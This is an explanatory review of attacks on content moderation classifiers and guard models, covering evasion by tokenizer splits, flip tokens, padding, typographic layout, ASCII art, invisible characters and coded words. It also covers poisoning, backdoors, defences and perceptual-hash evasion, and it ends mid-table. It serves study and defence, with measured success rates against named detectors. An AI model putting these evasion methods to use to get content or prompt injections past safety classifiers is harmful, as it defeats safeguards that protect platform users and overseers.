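# Attacks on content moderation classifiers: evasion, poisoned training data, and the cost of missed violations

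## How does a moderation classifier work, and where can an attacker reach it?

Content moderation means finding material that breaks an online service's rules and deciding what to do with it. Large services do much of this with moderation classifiers, which are machine-learning models that score how likely a post, image or message is to break a stated policy. Some platforms train their own. Others, called buyers here, run a classifier that an outside vendor trained, whether they pay for it or download it free. Companies that offer chatbots use guard models, which are moderation classifiers that screen users' messages to a language model or the model's replies.

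People who want to get prohibited material past a moderation classifier can use an evasion attack, changing the content so that the classifier scores a violation as permitted. They can also use data poisoning, adding or altering training examples so that the trained classifier makes the errors they want. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a learned exception that makes the classifier err when a particular signal (the trigger) is present and behave normally otherwise. Which attacks a person can try depends on which parts of the system they can access.

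### One post, from upload to verdict

When someone uploads a picture with a caption, a large platform typically first compares it with material it has already removed, often using perceptual hashes, short fingerprints that stay nearly the same when someone edits a file slightly. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) shows why this matching is difficult with three pictures: a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it with a menu bar along the top, and a near-identical picture in which two changed words make the headline true. People easily see that only the third makes a different claim. A matching system removes the true headline too if its settings are loose, and misses the screenshot if they are tight.

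If nothing matches, the classifier scores the post, and a separate step determines what happens to it. At Meta, one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and an enforcement system then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to reviewers. Bluesky, a social network with nearly 40 million users, divides the job between two organisations. It sends images in posts to Hive, a commercial vendor whose classifier returns scores for about a hundred visual concepts. Bluesky's rule code then compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds and attaches a label such as "porn" or "self-harm", and the app hides the post or puts a warning over it. Outsiders can study the outcome because Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as a public log. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.6 million of the labels Bluesky put on posts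 in 2025.

The threshold is the score above which a service removes or blocks content or sends it to a person. With a single threshold, software has to decide every case. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, analyse a design with two thresholds, in which software clears everything below the lower one and acts on everything above the upper one, and people review the band between. A wider band improves accuracy but takes more of reviewers' time, and in their simulations the extra review eventually brings almost no benefit. Other designs rank posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates moderators who review posts in order of hate score, highest first, until their hours run out, so the effective threshold depends on how many moderators speak the language. Executives also change thresholds.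 Kayyali (2025), in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, quotes Mark Zuckerberg's announcement that Meta would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

How much people still do varies by company and by rule. Singh and colleagues used the delay between a post and its label as a sign of whether a person or software had applied it. The median delay was 5.5 seconds for "porn", 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant", and Bluesky's transparency report confirms that moderators apply the last two by hand. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes automated systems that decide essentially every item in their scope unless the law requires a person, while staff sample the decisions to measure their quality. Where people do review cases, software sets the order. It puts posts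 that risk offline harm or have a large audience first, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022). *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes language models that point the reviewer to the relevant clause of the policy.

Users can object to a verdict in both directions. They report posts that stayed up, though software rather than a person may settle the report at Meta, and they appeal against removals. Agarwal and colleagues show that these objections yield hard minimums. If a platform removes a million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals on the original evidence and under the same rules, then about 4.7% of the removals were wrong at the least, however many other users never bothered to appeal. Posts that come down after a confirmed report set a minimum for missed violations in the same way. Both minimums shrink if some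 reversals were goodwill gestures and not real corrections. (The figures are an illustration; the paper is purely theoretical.)

Finally, past verdicts influence later ones. Meta's reviewers label which policy a post broke, and the company trains its classifiers on those labels. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system that keeps a library of past cases instead of retraining. Cases that are similar enough to a new post vote on its verdict. The system adds new cases from the live logs after moderators audit a sample of each batch. In both systems, an uncorrected wrong verdict can lead to more wrong verdicts.

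### How a text classifier learns

A model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with an ID number. Most language models use byte-pair encoding. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) describes how this algorithm starts from single characters, finds the most common pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. If "t" and "h" are the most common pair, "th" becomes a symbol, and a later round may merge "th" with "e". *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) points out that the vocabulary therefore depends on the text used to build it. Common words end up as one token and rare or misspelt words as several, so two spellings that look almost the same to a person can reach the classifier as quite different sequences of numbers.

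Developers usually start from a base model already trained on large amounts of general text and adjust it on examples that people have labelled as violating or permitted. For each example, the model produces a score p between 0 and 1. The label y is 1 for a violation and 0 for permitted content. The standard penalty is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the score is close to the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce the average penalty over all the examples.

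The formula does not include the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that developers of the company's traditional classifiers curate thousands of examples, and the classifier has to infer the rule from what the unsafe ones have in common. It can learn any regularity that lowers the penalty, including an accidental one or one that an attacker supplied. Profanity may be an accidental one. The hate-speech study inspected the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores and found that 38%, on average across languages, were offensive but did not target a protected group.

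OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the written policy as an input along with the content, so a policy change needs no retraining. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them, and they are slow and expensive to run. Before using its own equivalent of these models, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers to choose which content the slower model should assess, so an attacker's content that gets past the small classifiers may never reach the slower model.

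### Counting the errors

Singh and colleagues also drew 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Two authors judged each post against Bluesky's policies, and a third broke ties.

| | Bluesky labelled it | Bluesky did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators judged it violating | 6 | 21 (missed violations) | 27 |
| Annotators judged it permitted | 0 (wrongful flags) | 973 | 973 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

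A missed violation, or false negative, is violating content that the system passes. A wrongful flag, or false positive, is permitted content that it treats as a violation. Recall is the share of all violations that the system catches, here 6 of 27, or 22%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, here 6 of 6. Prevalence is the share of all content that is violating, here 2.7% of posts (some platforms count views instead). Overall accuracy is a poor measure when prevalence is this low. Bluesky's verdicts were right for 97.9% of the posts, but a system that passed everything would have been right for 97.3%.

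The recall figure is imprecise because it is based on only 27 violations, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 41%. It also combines two very different results. Bluesky's system caught 6 of the 10 violations in the categories it automates. The other 17 fell under labels that human moderators apply, mostly after a report, and none had been labeled.

Six posts are too few to estimate precision, so the team checked a separate sample of 1,000 labelled posts and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of them. That sample gave nine categories equal weight. Weighting them by how often Bluesky applied each label raises agreement to about 95%, because "porn" makes up most of the labels and the annotators agreed with every one they checked. They agreed with only half of the "rude" labels, though they often had to judge replies without seeing the conversation.

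Precision depends on the prevalence of violations as well as on the classifier. A classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of permitted posts has a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the items are violations. At Bluesky's prevalence, the same classifier has a precision of 33%.

Platforms sometimes publish a figure that resembles recall but measures something else. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) states that, for most categories, technology finds more than 90% of the content the company acts on before anyone reports it. This percentage excludes violations that nobody found, because its denominator is the content Meta acted on. All six labelled posts in the Bluesky sample carried labels that Bluesky applies mainly by machine, so Meta's method would probably have given Bluesky a figure close to 100%, even though its recall was 22%.

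Some violations are missed after the classifier has scored an image, when rules turn the scores into labels. Singh and colleagues searched 40 million posts for unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 36 violations that Bluesky had missed. They ran these images through Hive's classifier and a copy of Bluesky's published rules. In 22 cases, a relevant score was above 0.55 but below the threshold. In the other 14, Hive's classifier gave a high score to a visual concept that no rule covered. The published rules date from 2024 and may have changed since, although they reproduced 93% of Bluesky's labels on the comparison images.

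### Why guard models are a separate case

Much recent research on attacks tests guard models, and its numbers do not transfer directly to a social network, partly because the content differs. People on social media mostly state their views, whereas people using a chatbot ask questions and give instructions. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, collected 10,166 prompts from the public demo of a chatbot called Vicuna and ran existing moderation tools on them. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts. Perspective, which *Opir* (2026) describes as a widely used tool that grew out of social-media data, caught 2.7%. Both were usually right when they flagged something. To isolate the effect of the training data, Lin and colleagues then trained the same small model on different data sets. It caught 19% of the toxic prompts after training on Jigsaw's toxicity data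 and 69% after training on ToxicChat's own examples.

Those tools are now old, and training has closed much of the gap. OpenAI's 2023 classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 20.6% on ToxicChat, while OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports about 79–80% for the 2025 models. But a guard model can still do well on one kind of rule and badly on another. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guard models in eight domains. Llama Guard 4, a free model from Meta, caught 55–60% of violations in the social media items, 76% in cybersecurity and 4% in items based on the EU's AI Act. Language models wrote the test items from published rules, with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so even the social media figure doesn't measure performance on a live platform. Violations on real platforms also appear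 in usernames, audio, comments and coded emoji, as CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* documents for antisemitic material.

Platform classifiers and guard models also differ in who reads the text that gets past them. On a platform, the final reader is a person. The attack in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) relies on this, because altered text does its harm as long as people can read it, however software interprets it. Text that gets past a guard model goes to a language model, where it must still produce the effect the attacker wants.

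The consequences of a mistake also differ between platform classifiers and guard models. When a platform classifier wrongly flags a post, someone's speech is taken down, and a violation it misses stays public until someone reports it. A guard model's false alarm typically denies one user an answer. If it misses a violation, the language model's own safety training may still prevent the harm, since companies such as OpenAI use guards as one layer among several. An experiment on a guard model can reveal a weakness that platform classifiers share, for instance in how they tokenize text or learn from labels, but its success rate therefore applies only to the system tested.

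### Who can reach which part

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they control and know. Evasion happens after deployment, and the attacker needs to control only the submitted content. Data poisoning happens during training, and the attacker needs to control some of the training examples. In what NIST calls model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. A backdoor planted through data requires access at both stages, because the attacker puts the trigger into training examples and later into the content meant to get past the classifier.

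| Point of attack | Who has access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted content | Any user | Evasion; also the place where an attacker presents the trigger of an existing backdoor |
| Labelled data | Annotators, data suppliers, employees | Poisoning; a backdoor if the altered examples share a trigger |
| Pretrained base model | The vendor or its employees; anyone who can replace the published files | A backdoor that can carry over into classifiers built on the model |
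| Retraining loop | Users, through posts, reports and appeals; reviewers | Poisoning, and possibly a backdoor |
| Surrounding code (tokenizer, rules, thresholds) | Employees, vendors, maintainers of outside software libraries | A backdoor if the change responds to a trigger; otherwise errors across the board, with the model itself intact |

Ordinary users mostly have black-box access, meaning they can submit content and see the verdict but have no access to the model or its training data. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker like this, who has a normal account and can sometimes see the confidence score. How much the attacker learns from each attempt depends on the platform. Bluesky's public log, which lets researchers audit its moderation, also shows anyone who posts a test image which label it received, often within seconds.

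Users can get examples into the training data through the retraining loop without inside help, but their control is limited. They choose what to post or report, while a reviewer or an automated system normally assigns the label. NIST has a separate category, "clean-label" poisoning, for attacks in which the attacker supplies examples but doesn't control their labels. An annotator or data supplier, by contrast, can attach a false label to an otherwise ordinary post.

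Employees and vendors can reach the code around the model, where a small change may affect every verdict. NVIDIA's in-house attack testers, the AI Red Team, have shown that someone who can modify a language model's tokenizer files can corrupt the conversion of text to token IDs. The model then processes something other than what the user wrote, even though its weights and training data are unchanged. A text classifier is vulnerable to the same attack if it loads its tokenizer from a file without checking the file.

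## How can altered text pass a classifier that would catch the original?

An attacker can easily get text past a classifier by deleting every offensive word. It is harder to also preserve the meaning for the person or language model that reads the text next, and some researchers have checked for this much more carefully than others.

These attacks predate guard models. In 2017 Hosseini and colleagues tried to deceive Perspective by misspelling abusive words or putting punctuation between their letters, as Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues recount in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2023). In *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (2019), Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos automated the idea with a program that scrambled the letters of toxic words or swapped in lookalike characters and similar words, and padded comments with harmless text. A classifier built on BERT, an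 early Google language model, caught 91% of toxic Wikipedia comments before the changes and about 60% afterwards. On tweets, the share of toxic posts it caught fell from 72% to 34%. Ten people rated original or altered versions of 200 comments and did not find the altered ones significantly less toxic, but with only two ratings per version, the check could have missed a modest drop in toxicity.

Later studies show more precisely why a classifier misses things a reader would see. The tokenizer may split a word in an unexpected place, the classifier may have learned to associate a phrase with one verdict, or the text's layout may convey the message. For example, a gardening forum might ban umbrella adverts and train a text classifier to catch them.

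### A word splits in the wrong place

Suppose an advertiser types "rumbrella". People read it as a misspelling of "umbrella", but many tokenizers split a word from left to right, so they may take "rum" first and then split the rest. The classifier then never receives the token "umbrella", which it learned to associate with adverts. A Unigram tokenizer instead compares the possible ways to split the whole word and picks the most probable one. It may well choose "r" and "umbrella", so the classifier receives the token it was trained on.

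In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) measured how much this matters. They work for HiddenLayer, a security company that also makes guard models. Their program finds the words that most influence a classifier's verdict and puts one letter in front of them. They tested it on nine freely available classifiers, using 1,000 examples for each. Three of the classifiers detect toxicity, three spam, and three prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model abandon its instructions and follow the attacker's. For each task, one classifier used byte-pair encoding, one used WordPiece (a related left-to-right method) and one used Unigram. The table gives the share of correctly caught texts that passed after the change.

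| Task | Byte-pair encoding | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 25.3% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.3% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Prompt injection | 2.1% | 11.9% | 0% |

Each figure comes from a single classifier, so training, rather than the tokenizer, may explain some of the differences. To better isolate the tokenizer's effect, Schulz and colleagues kept the vulnerable classifiers but first split the text with a Unigram tokenizer, then translated the pieces into the tokens each classifier expected. The attack's success rate against the WordPiece toxicity classifier dropped from 76% to 23%, so bad splits explain most of that classifier's weakness. Against the byte-pair toxicity classifier, it dropped only from 25% to 19%.

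Unigram tokenizers have their own weaknesses. Schulz and colleagues cite an earlier attack by Chester that targets them, but it often produces text that the language model behind the guard can't fully interpret.

There is little evidence that messages altered by TokenBreak keep their meaning. The paper prints altered texts that are plainly readable, but it includes no reader study. For prompt injection, it tests two altered prompts on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which responded much as it had to the originals, though in one case it refused both versions. The attack also uses the classifier's confidence scores, which ordinary users of a platform often can't see.

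### A harmless phrase outweighs the violation

Now suppose the gardening forum took its examples of permitted posts from a recipe board, where most posts end with "serves four", while none of the umbrella adverts do. The classifier can lower its training penalty by treating the phrase as evidence that a post is permitted. An advertiser can then add "serves four" to make an advert more likely to pass, and readers will still see an umbrella advert, though with an odd ending.

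The effect is easy to calculate for a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase and converts the total, t, into a score of 1/(1 + e^−t). An advert with a total of 2 scores 0.88. If "serves four" has a weight of −3, adding it lowers the total to −1 and the score to 0.27. Modern classifiers combine words in more complicated ways, but they can also learn to associate a phrase with one verdict.

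*EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025) describes how a short, meaningless string caused an older version of HiddenLayer's own classifier to pass a prompt injection. HiddenLayer's researchers call sequences that change a classifier's verdict "flip tokens". To find more, they looked for sequences that are much more common in public collections of harmless prompts than in collections of attacks, or the reverse. With access to a model, they could also try the entries in its tokenizer's vocabulary. They then added each candidate to 100 prompts and counted how many verdicts changed.

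The technique worked on a commercial prompt-injection detector and on Qwen3Guard, a free guard model that judges whether content is harmful. Single sequences changed some verdicts by the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, and combinations changed more. The same combinations also affected a larger version, so the weakness probably comes from the models' shared training rather than the small model's limited ability. Schulz and Yeung also wrote harmless prompts that a detector flagged as attacks, which someone could use to overwhelm a security team with false alarms.

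They published examples but no overall success rate. They attribute the flip tokens to unbalanced training data, which fits the way they found the sequences, but they didn't report rebalancing the data to see whether the flip tokens disappeared. To show that the message survives, they give an example of an attack that still works on GPT-4o with the extra string attached. Flip tokens resemble backdoor triggers, although nobody planted them.

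Padding the text with harmless words is a cruder version of this attack, and it works much better against some toxicity classifiers than others. When Kurita and colleagues used padding alone, the BERT classifier's recall fell only from 91% to 88% on Wikipedia comments and from 72% to 65% on tweets. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, added positive words to short toxic phrases. This got 8% of the phrases past Perspective, 68% past OpenAI's moderation model and 96% past Meta's Llama Guard 3.

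### The layout carries the message

The umbrella advertiser could also post a hotel review: "The lobby lends out **umbrellas**, the pool is perfect **for** children, and the gift shop had a **sale** on." Readers notice that the bold words form "umbrellas for sale," but a classifier that ignores bold type receives an ordinary review in which "umbrellas" and "sale" are unrelated.

Yang and colleagues exploited this gap with a typographic attack. They placed hateful, violent, sexual, insulting or self-harm sentences of at most ten words inside glowing reviews of hotels, films and products, and used spacing, emphasis and arrangement to make the sentences stand out. They started with 108 combinations of these features and asked 120 people which ones made the harmful words easiest to recognise. Another 250 people then saw texts in the best 21 styles, said whether each contained anything harmful,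 and typed the words they had noticed. The researchers checked the typed answers by hand and found that, on average, 80% of participants had recognised the harmful content. The attack used the ten styles with the highest recognition rates.

This is the most careful check in these studies of whether the message survives, but it probably gives an upper limit on how often readers would recognize the harm. Participants knew they were looking for harmful content, unlike people scrolling through a feed. Other participants, who saw only harmless texts, reported harm in about 3% of their judgements, so participants weren't simply answering yes.

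The researchers tried the attack on thirteen moderation systems, including Perspective, Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, OpenAI's moderation model, Llama Guard 3 and several general-purpense language models. Each attack could submit up to three versions of a text, and it counted as undetected if any one of them passed. The systems detected under 1% of attacks, in styles that at least 86% of people could read. On a real platform, a user whose first two versions were caught might already have lost the account or drawn a reviewer's attention.

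Yang and colleagues report results for a single attempt against ten systems, using a style of disguise that 92% of people recognised. Without the disguise, the systems caught between 45% and 100% of the texts, depending on the system and category. With it, eight of the ten caught less than 6% in every category of harm, while Azure caught 12–17% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught 7–12%. Four older toxicity classifiers, built on BERT and related models, caught 15–20% of the disguised texts on a single attempt.

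Mixing the harmful words into a review, with no special styling, got about 70% of the texts past Perspective, and the best typographic style raised this to 99%. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from diluting the harmful words with the review's text. The styling also shows human readers which words to read.

Berezin and colleagues tested toxic phrases written in ASCII art, which uses keyboard characters to draw large letters. Readers can see the letters because the rows are stacked, but a language model receives the rows as one long sequence of slashes, bars and spaces. The team's benchmark, ToxASCII, contains 26 toxic phrases, each drawn in 271 fonts, for a total of 7,046 samples. Ten of the twelve systems they tested, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3, let through every toxic phrase drawn in standard fonts.

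The two exceptions were language models that seemed more robust than they were. Phi-3.5, for instance, let none of the toxic phrases through, but it also flagged harmless ones, and its F1 score was about what a system would get by calling everything toxic. When Berezin and colleagues asked the language models to write out the hidden words, none got a single phrase right, and they often answered "hello". The researchers chose fonts that they considered readable but did not test them on other people. Some of the 271 fonts may be hard for an ordinary reader to make out, so the perfect success rate shows that the phrases got past the classifiers, not necessarily that people could read the insults.

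### Character changes against prompt-injection detectors

Some of the most widely quoted evasion figures come from tests of systems that do not detect toxicity. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors of prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a language model's safety training). They tried twelve ways to change characters, such as adding accents, turning text upside down or using lookalike letters. They also tried eight search algorithms, which rank the words in a prompt by how much they affect the detector's verdict, then replace or misspell them until the prompt gets through.

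Hiding text in invisible characters attached to an emoji got every injection and every jailbreak past the detectors. A language model may be able to read those characters, but a person sees only the emoji, so the technique is useless to someone who wants to insult people on a social network. The 100% result is thus weak evidence about platform moderation. Upside-down text, which people can read with some effort, also got every jailbreak through, but only 64% of the injections.

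Averages across the techniques vary a great deal between detectors. The table shows the results for the 476 injection prompts. (The sixth detector, from NVIDIA, handles only jailbreaks.)

| Detector | Passed unaltered | Passed after character changes | Passed after word search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
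| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Hackett and colleagues count any altered prompt that a detector passes as a success, even if the detector also missed the original, which is why the first column matters. Azure's detector had already missed 41% of the original injections, so the alterations do not explain all of the 72% success rate against it. Meta's detector missed almost none of the originals, so nearly all of the successes against it came from the character changes. It was vulnerable to those changes but held up well against word search, while version 2 of Protect AI's detector showed the opposite pattern. A vendor that tests a detector against only one kind of alteration could easily misjudge how well it resists evasion.

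Hackett and colleagues checked whether altered prompts still worked, but they write that this needs more rigorous measurement. One of their published successes shows why, because the search replaced "sensitive" with "specific" in a request for information about a patient and so made it a different, less obviously improper request.

Some altered texts pass a toxicity classifier because they are no longer toxic. In *TaeBench*, Amazon researchers Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They ran 25 search methods against three toxicity classifiers and collected about 937,000 altered texts that the classifiers passed. People judged 88.5% of a sample of 200 still toxic and said about 80% read like something a person might write. In one text that was no longer toxic, the search had replaced "incompetent" with "capable" and also replaced the insult that followed, so the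 classifier was correct to pass it. After automatic filtering, about 265,000 texts remained, and people judged 94% of a sample of them toxic. Studies that count every changed verdict as a successful attack therefore somewhat overstate how often attacks succeed, although most of the altered texts in this study were missed violations.

### Coded words and real users

People on social media also avoid moderation without these technical methods by changing their language, and they create new terms when platforms ban old ones. Researchers call this language "algospeak". *Stronger Together* (2025) lists "unalive" for killing or suicide and "seggs" for sex. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), drawing on research by Steen and colleagues, reports that TikTok users have written "leg booty community" for "LGBT community". Berezin and colleagues point to Steam and Reddit users who post offensive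 ASCII art. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes how people in communities that promote eating disorders respell banned terms and use pictures of deer and fawns to romanticise frailty.

These examples are good evidence that users try to evade moderation, but they do not show how often they succeed. A coded word can become popular because people believe a platform suppresses the original, whether or not it does. Many people who use coded words, such as those discussing suicide prevention or their own sexuality, break no rules. A classifier that treats "unalive" as a sign of a violation will wrongly flag some of them.

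A coded word can pass a classifier that has seen few or no training examples of its new meaning, but readers may not know that meaning either. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, tried to measure this trade-off between evading detection and being understood. They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and changed between one and five words in each, using seven strategies that included respelling, emoji, paraphrase and code words. They then had seven language models classify each of the 700 versions as misinformation or not and, in a separate test, try to reconstruct the original words.

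For GPT-4o-mini, the disguises that best evaded detection were also the hardest to understand. It took an average of 2.7 code words to get half of the sentences past the model, but a single code word reduced correct reconstruction to about 40%. When words were misspelled instead, the model could reconstruct most of them, and it still flagged more than 80% of the sentences after five changes.

Human readers may understand coded text better than the language models that the experiment used in their place. Fillies and colleagues argue that people with more shared background can follow heavier coding, and members of an online community who use the same code words every day have that background. A human reviewer from outside the community might miss the meaning, as the classifier does.

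### What the defences recover, and what they cost

One defence is text normalisation, which undoes alterations before the classifier scores the text. Simple rules can delete invisible characters, replace lookalike letters and remove formatting. The Unigram translation step in TokenBreak treats bad splits in a similar way, and it reduced the attack's average success rate across the six vulnerable classifiers from 33% to 13%. Schulz and colleagues did not report how many permitted texts this step caused the classifiers to flag.

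Kurita and colleagues tried a more ambitious normaliser, a model that learns to restore altered words from their context. It needs context because an ordinary word such as "duck" can stand in for a profanity, and a rule that always replaced it would flag posts about birds. With this model, the classifier caught slightly more toxic Wikipedia comments with altered characters than BERT did, 64% compared with 61%. When the attack also added padding, both caught about 60%. On unaltered comments, the new classifier was about as precise as BERT, so it added few wrongful flags.

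Normalisation is even less useful against attacks that rely on layout. If a platform strips out colour and other formatting, an attacker can emphasise words with capital letters. Yang and colleagues report human recognition of about 80% for one such style, but they do not report detection rates after normalisation. Berezin and colleagues tried decoding ASCII art with handwritten rules, which failed even on simple cases because users draw letters inconsistently.

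Adversarial training recovers much more. Developers add correctly labelled altered texts to the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise altered violations. The table compares results for toxicity classifiers, where "Missed" is the share of altered violations that passed. The two teams used different attacks, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study and classifier | Missed before | Missed after | Effect on permitted text |
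|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues, BERT on Wikipedia comments | 40% | 24% | Precision on unaltered comments fell from about 55% to 51% |
| Kurita and colleagues, BERT on tweets | 66% | 55% | Precision on unaltered tweets fell from about 74% to 64% |
| Zhu and colleagues, DistilBERT | 75% | 15% | Wrongful flags on altered permitted text rose from 56% to 75% |
| Zhu and colleagues, detoxify | 54% | 23% | Wrongful flags on altered permitted text rose from 2% to 23% |

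The precision figures are calculated from the recall and F1 scores that Kurita and colleagues published. On tweets, wrongful flags rose from about 26 in every 100 flagged posts to 36. Zhu and colleagues reported much higher wrongful-flag rates, but they tested harmless texts that they had altered until some classifier labeled them toxic, so ordinary posts would produce far fewer errors.

Wrongful flags may rise because a classifier trained on altered texts that are nearly all toxic can learn to treat odd wording as a sign of toxicity. Zhu and colleagues added altered harmless texts and balanced the two kinds. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, then missed 16% of the altered violations, and its rate of wrongful flags fell to 53%, slightly below where it started. The free toxicity classifier detoxify still missed 23%, and its rate of wrongful flags fell to 4%. The detoxify percentages appear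 to rest on only 126 harmless texts, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, much of the increase in wrongful flags seems to come from one-sided training data rather than from adversarial training itself.

A classifier trained on altered text may also fail against kinds of alteration missing from its training data. Bespalov and colleagues tested this by retraining a tweet classifier on five attacks and then running a sixth against it. The sixth attack succeeded 72% of the time against the original classifier and 6% of the time after retraining. This is encouraging, although all six attacks were similar, relying on changes to words and characters. Retraining also made the classifier worse at ordinary moderation, lowering its average recall across the categories of permitted, offensive and hateful tweets from 71% to 64%. Training on a single attack avoided that loss and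 still reduced the attack's success rate to 11%, but that attack was already in the classifier's training data.

The obvious defence against layout attacks is to have software examine an image of the post as readers see it. Berezin and colleagues tested two programs that read text from images, Tesseract and EasyOCR, on pictures of ASCII art. Both returned isolated symbols and none of the toxic phrases. Such programs would probably read the reviews in Yang and colleagues' attack more easily, but transcribing all the words in order would produce the same harmless-looking text as before. The software would have to detect which words stand out. A model that interprets images more generally might manage this, and Berezin and colleagues recommend the approach, but they did not test it. The language models in their study date from 2024 and early 2025 and received only text, so the results don't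 show what current models could do with a picture of the post.

Recognising that a post contains ASCII art is easier than reading the art. Seven of the nine language models detected it with an F1 score above 90% for standard fonts. A platform could send all such posts to human reviewers, but this would also delay every harmless drawing. Most scores were much lower for two fonts that the researchers designed to confuse the models, so determined users could still avoid review.

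Finally, a platform can limit how many versions of a post someone may try, which helps more against attacks that need many queries. Bespalov and colleagues' word-changing attack took an average of 48 queries per tweet, and 75 to 78 after adversarial training. A limit could make so many attempts slow and conspicuous without flagging any additional posts. It would do little against the attack of Yang and colleagues, who allowed only one or three attempts in their tests because platforms may restrict repeated submissions. With one attempt, every system missed at least 80% of the disguised texts.

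Attackers can also search for effective changes on one classifier and use the results against another. Zhu and colleagues created altered texts using classifiers on their own computers, then sent them to other systems. OpenAI's moderation model missed 22% of those based on Wikipedia comments and 36% of those based on tweets, while an early version of Llama Guard missed 77% and 67%. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-3.5, missed only 9% and 7%, but it flagged 60% and 50% of the altered harmless texts. Hackett and colleagues used version 2 of Protect AI's detector, which anyone can download, to work out which words to change in attacks on Azure's. For injection prompts, this improved seven of their eight search methods, by up to ten percentage points. If a platform runs a classifier that is free to download, an attacker can search for weaknesses in the same model without querying the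 platform. People can also learn coded words from other users instead of searching for weaknesses themselves.

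## How are image classifiers and image fingerprints evaded?

Platforms check images with classifiers and perceptual hashes, which fail in different ways. A classifier estimates whether a new picture breaks a rule, such as a ban on nudity. A perceptual hash lets a platform recognise copies of a picture that someone has already judged. Only the hash is much use against some violations, such as posting an intimate photo without the subject's consent. The photo can look exactly like one posted with consent, so a classifier can't distinguish the two, but a platform that has the photo's hash can block further copies.

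An attacker can get a banned image past a hash by altering a copy until its fingerprint is too different from the stored one to match. Attackers can also alter an innocent picture so that it matches a banned one.

### From picture to fingerprint

PDQ, a hash function that Meta published in 2019, turns a picture into 256 bits. It discards the colour, shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and applies a discrete cosine transform. The transform describes the picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. PDQ keeps the strengths of 256 broad patterns and records a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for the rest. Fine detail hardly affects the hash, so resizing a picture or saving it in another format changes few bits.

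Suppose a simpler hash function keeps only eight patterns, and a banned picture has strengths of 9, 2, 7, 1, 3, 8, 6 and 4. The median is 5, so the hash is 10100110. A light edit that swaps the last two strengths flips both bits, because both strengths were close to the median. Software compares two hashes by counting the positions where they differ, and reports a match if the count is no higher than a chosen cut-off.

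| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the banned picture |
|---|---|---|
| Banned picture | 10100110 | 0 |
| Lightly edited copy | 10100101 | 2 |
| Heavily edited copy | 10011010 | 4 |
| Unrelated holiday photo | 01101010 | 4 |

A cut-off of 2 catches the lightly edited copy but misses the heavily edited one. A cut-off of 4 catches both but also flags the holiday photo.

Two unrelated PDQ hashes differ in about 128 bits on average, but some pairs are much closer. *Squint Hard Enough* (Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, 2023) compared 157 different photographs with one another and found that the closest pair differed in only 92 bits. Platforms compare each upload with every hash in a database, so the chance of a false match grows with the size of the database. If one comparison in a billion gives a false match, a platform with 100,000 hashes will wrongly flag about one upload in 10,000.

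Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, estimated how many innocent images PDQ would flag at different cut-offs. They measured the error rate with a database of 100,000 ordinary pictures and applied it to the 4.5 billion images WhatsApp users shared each day in 2017.

| PDQ cut-off | Innocent images flagged per day | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|
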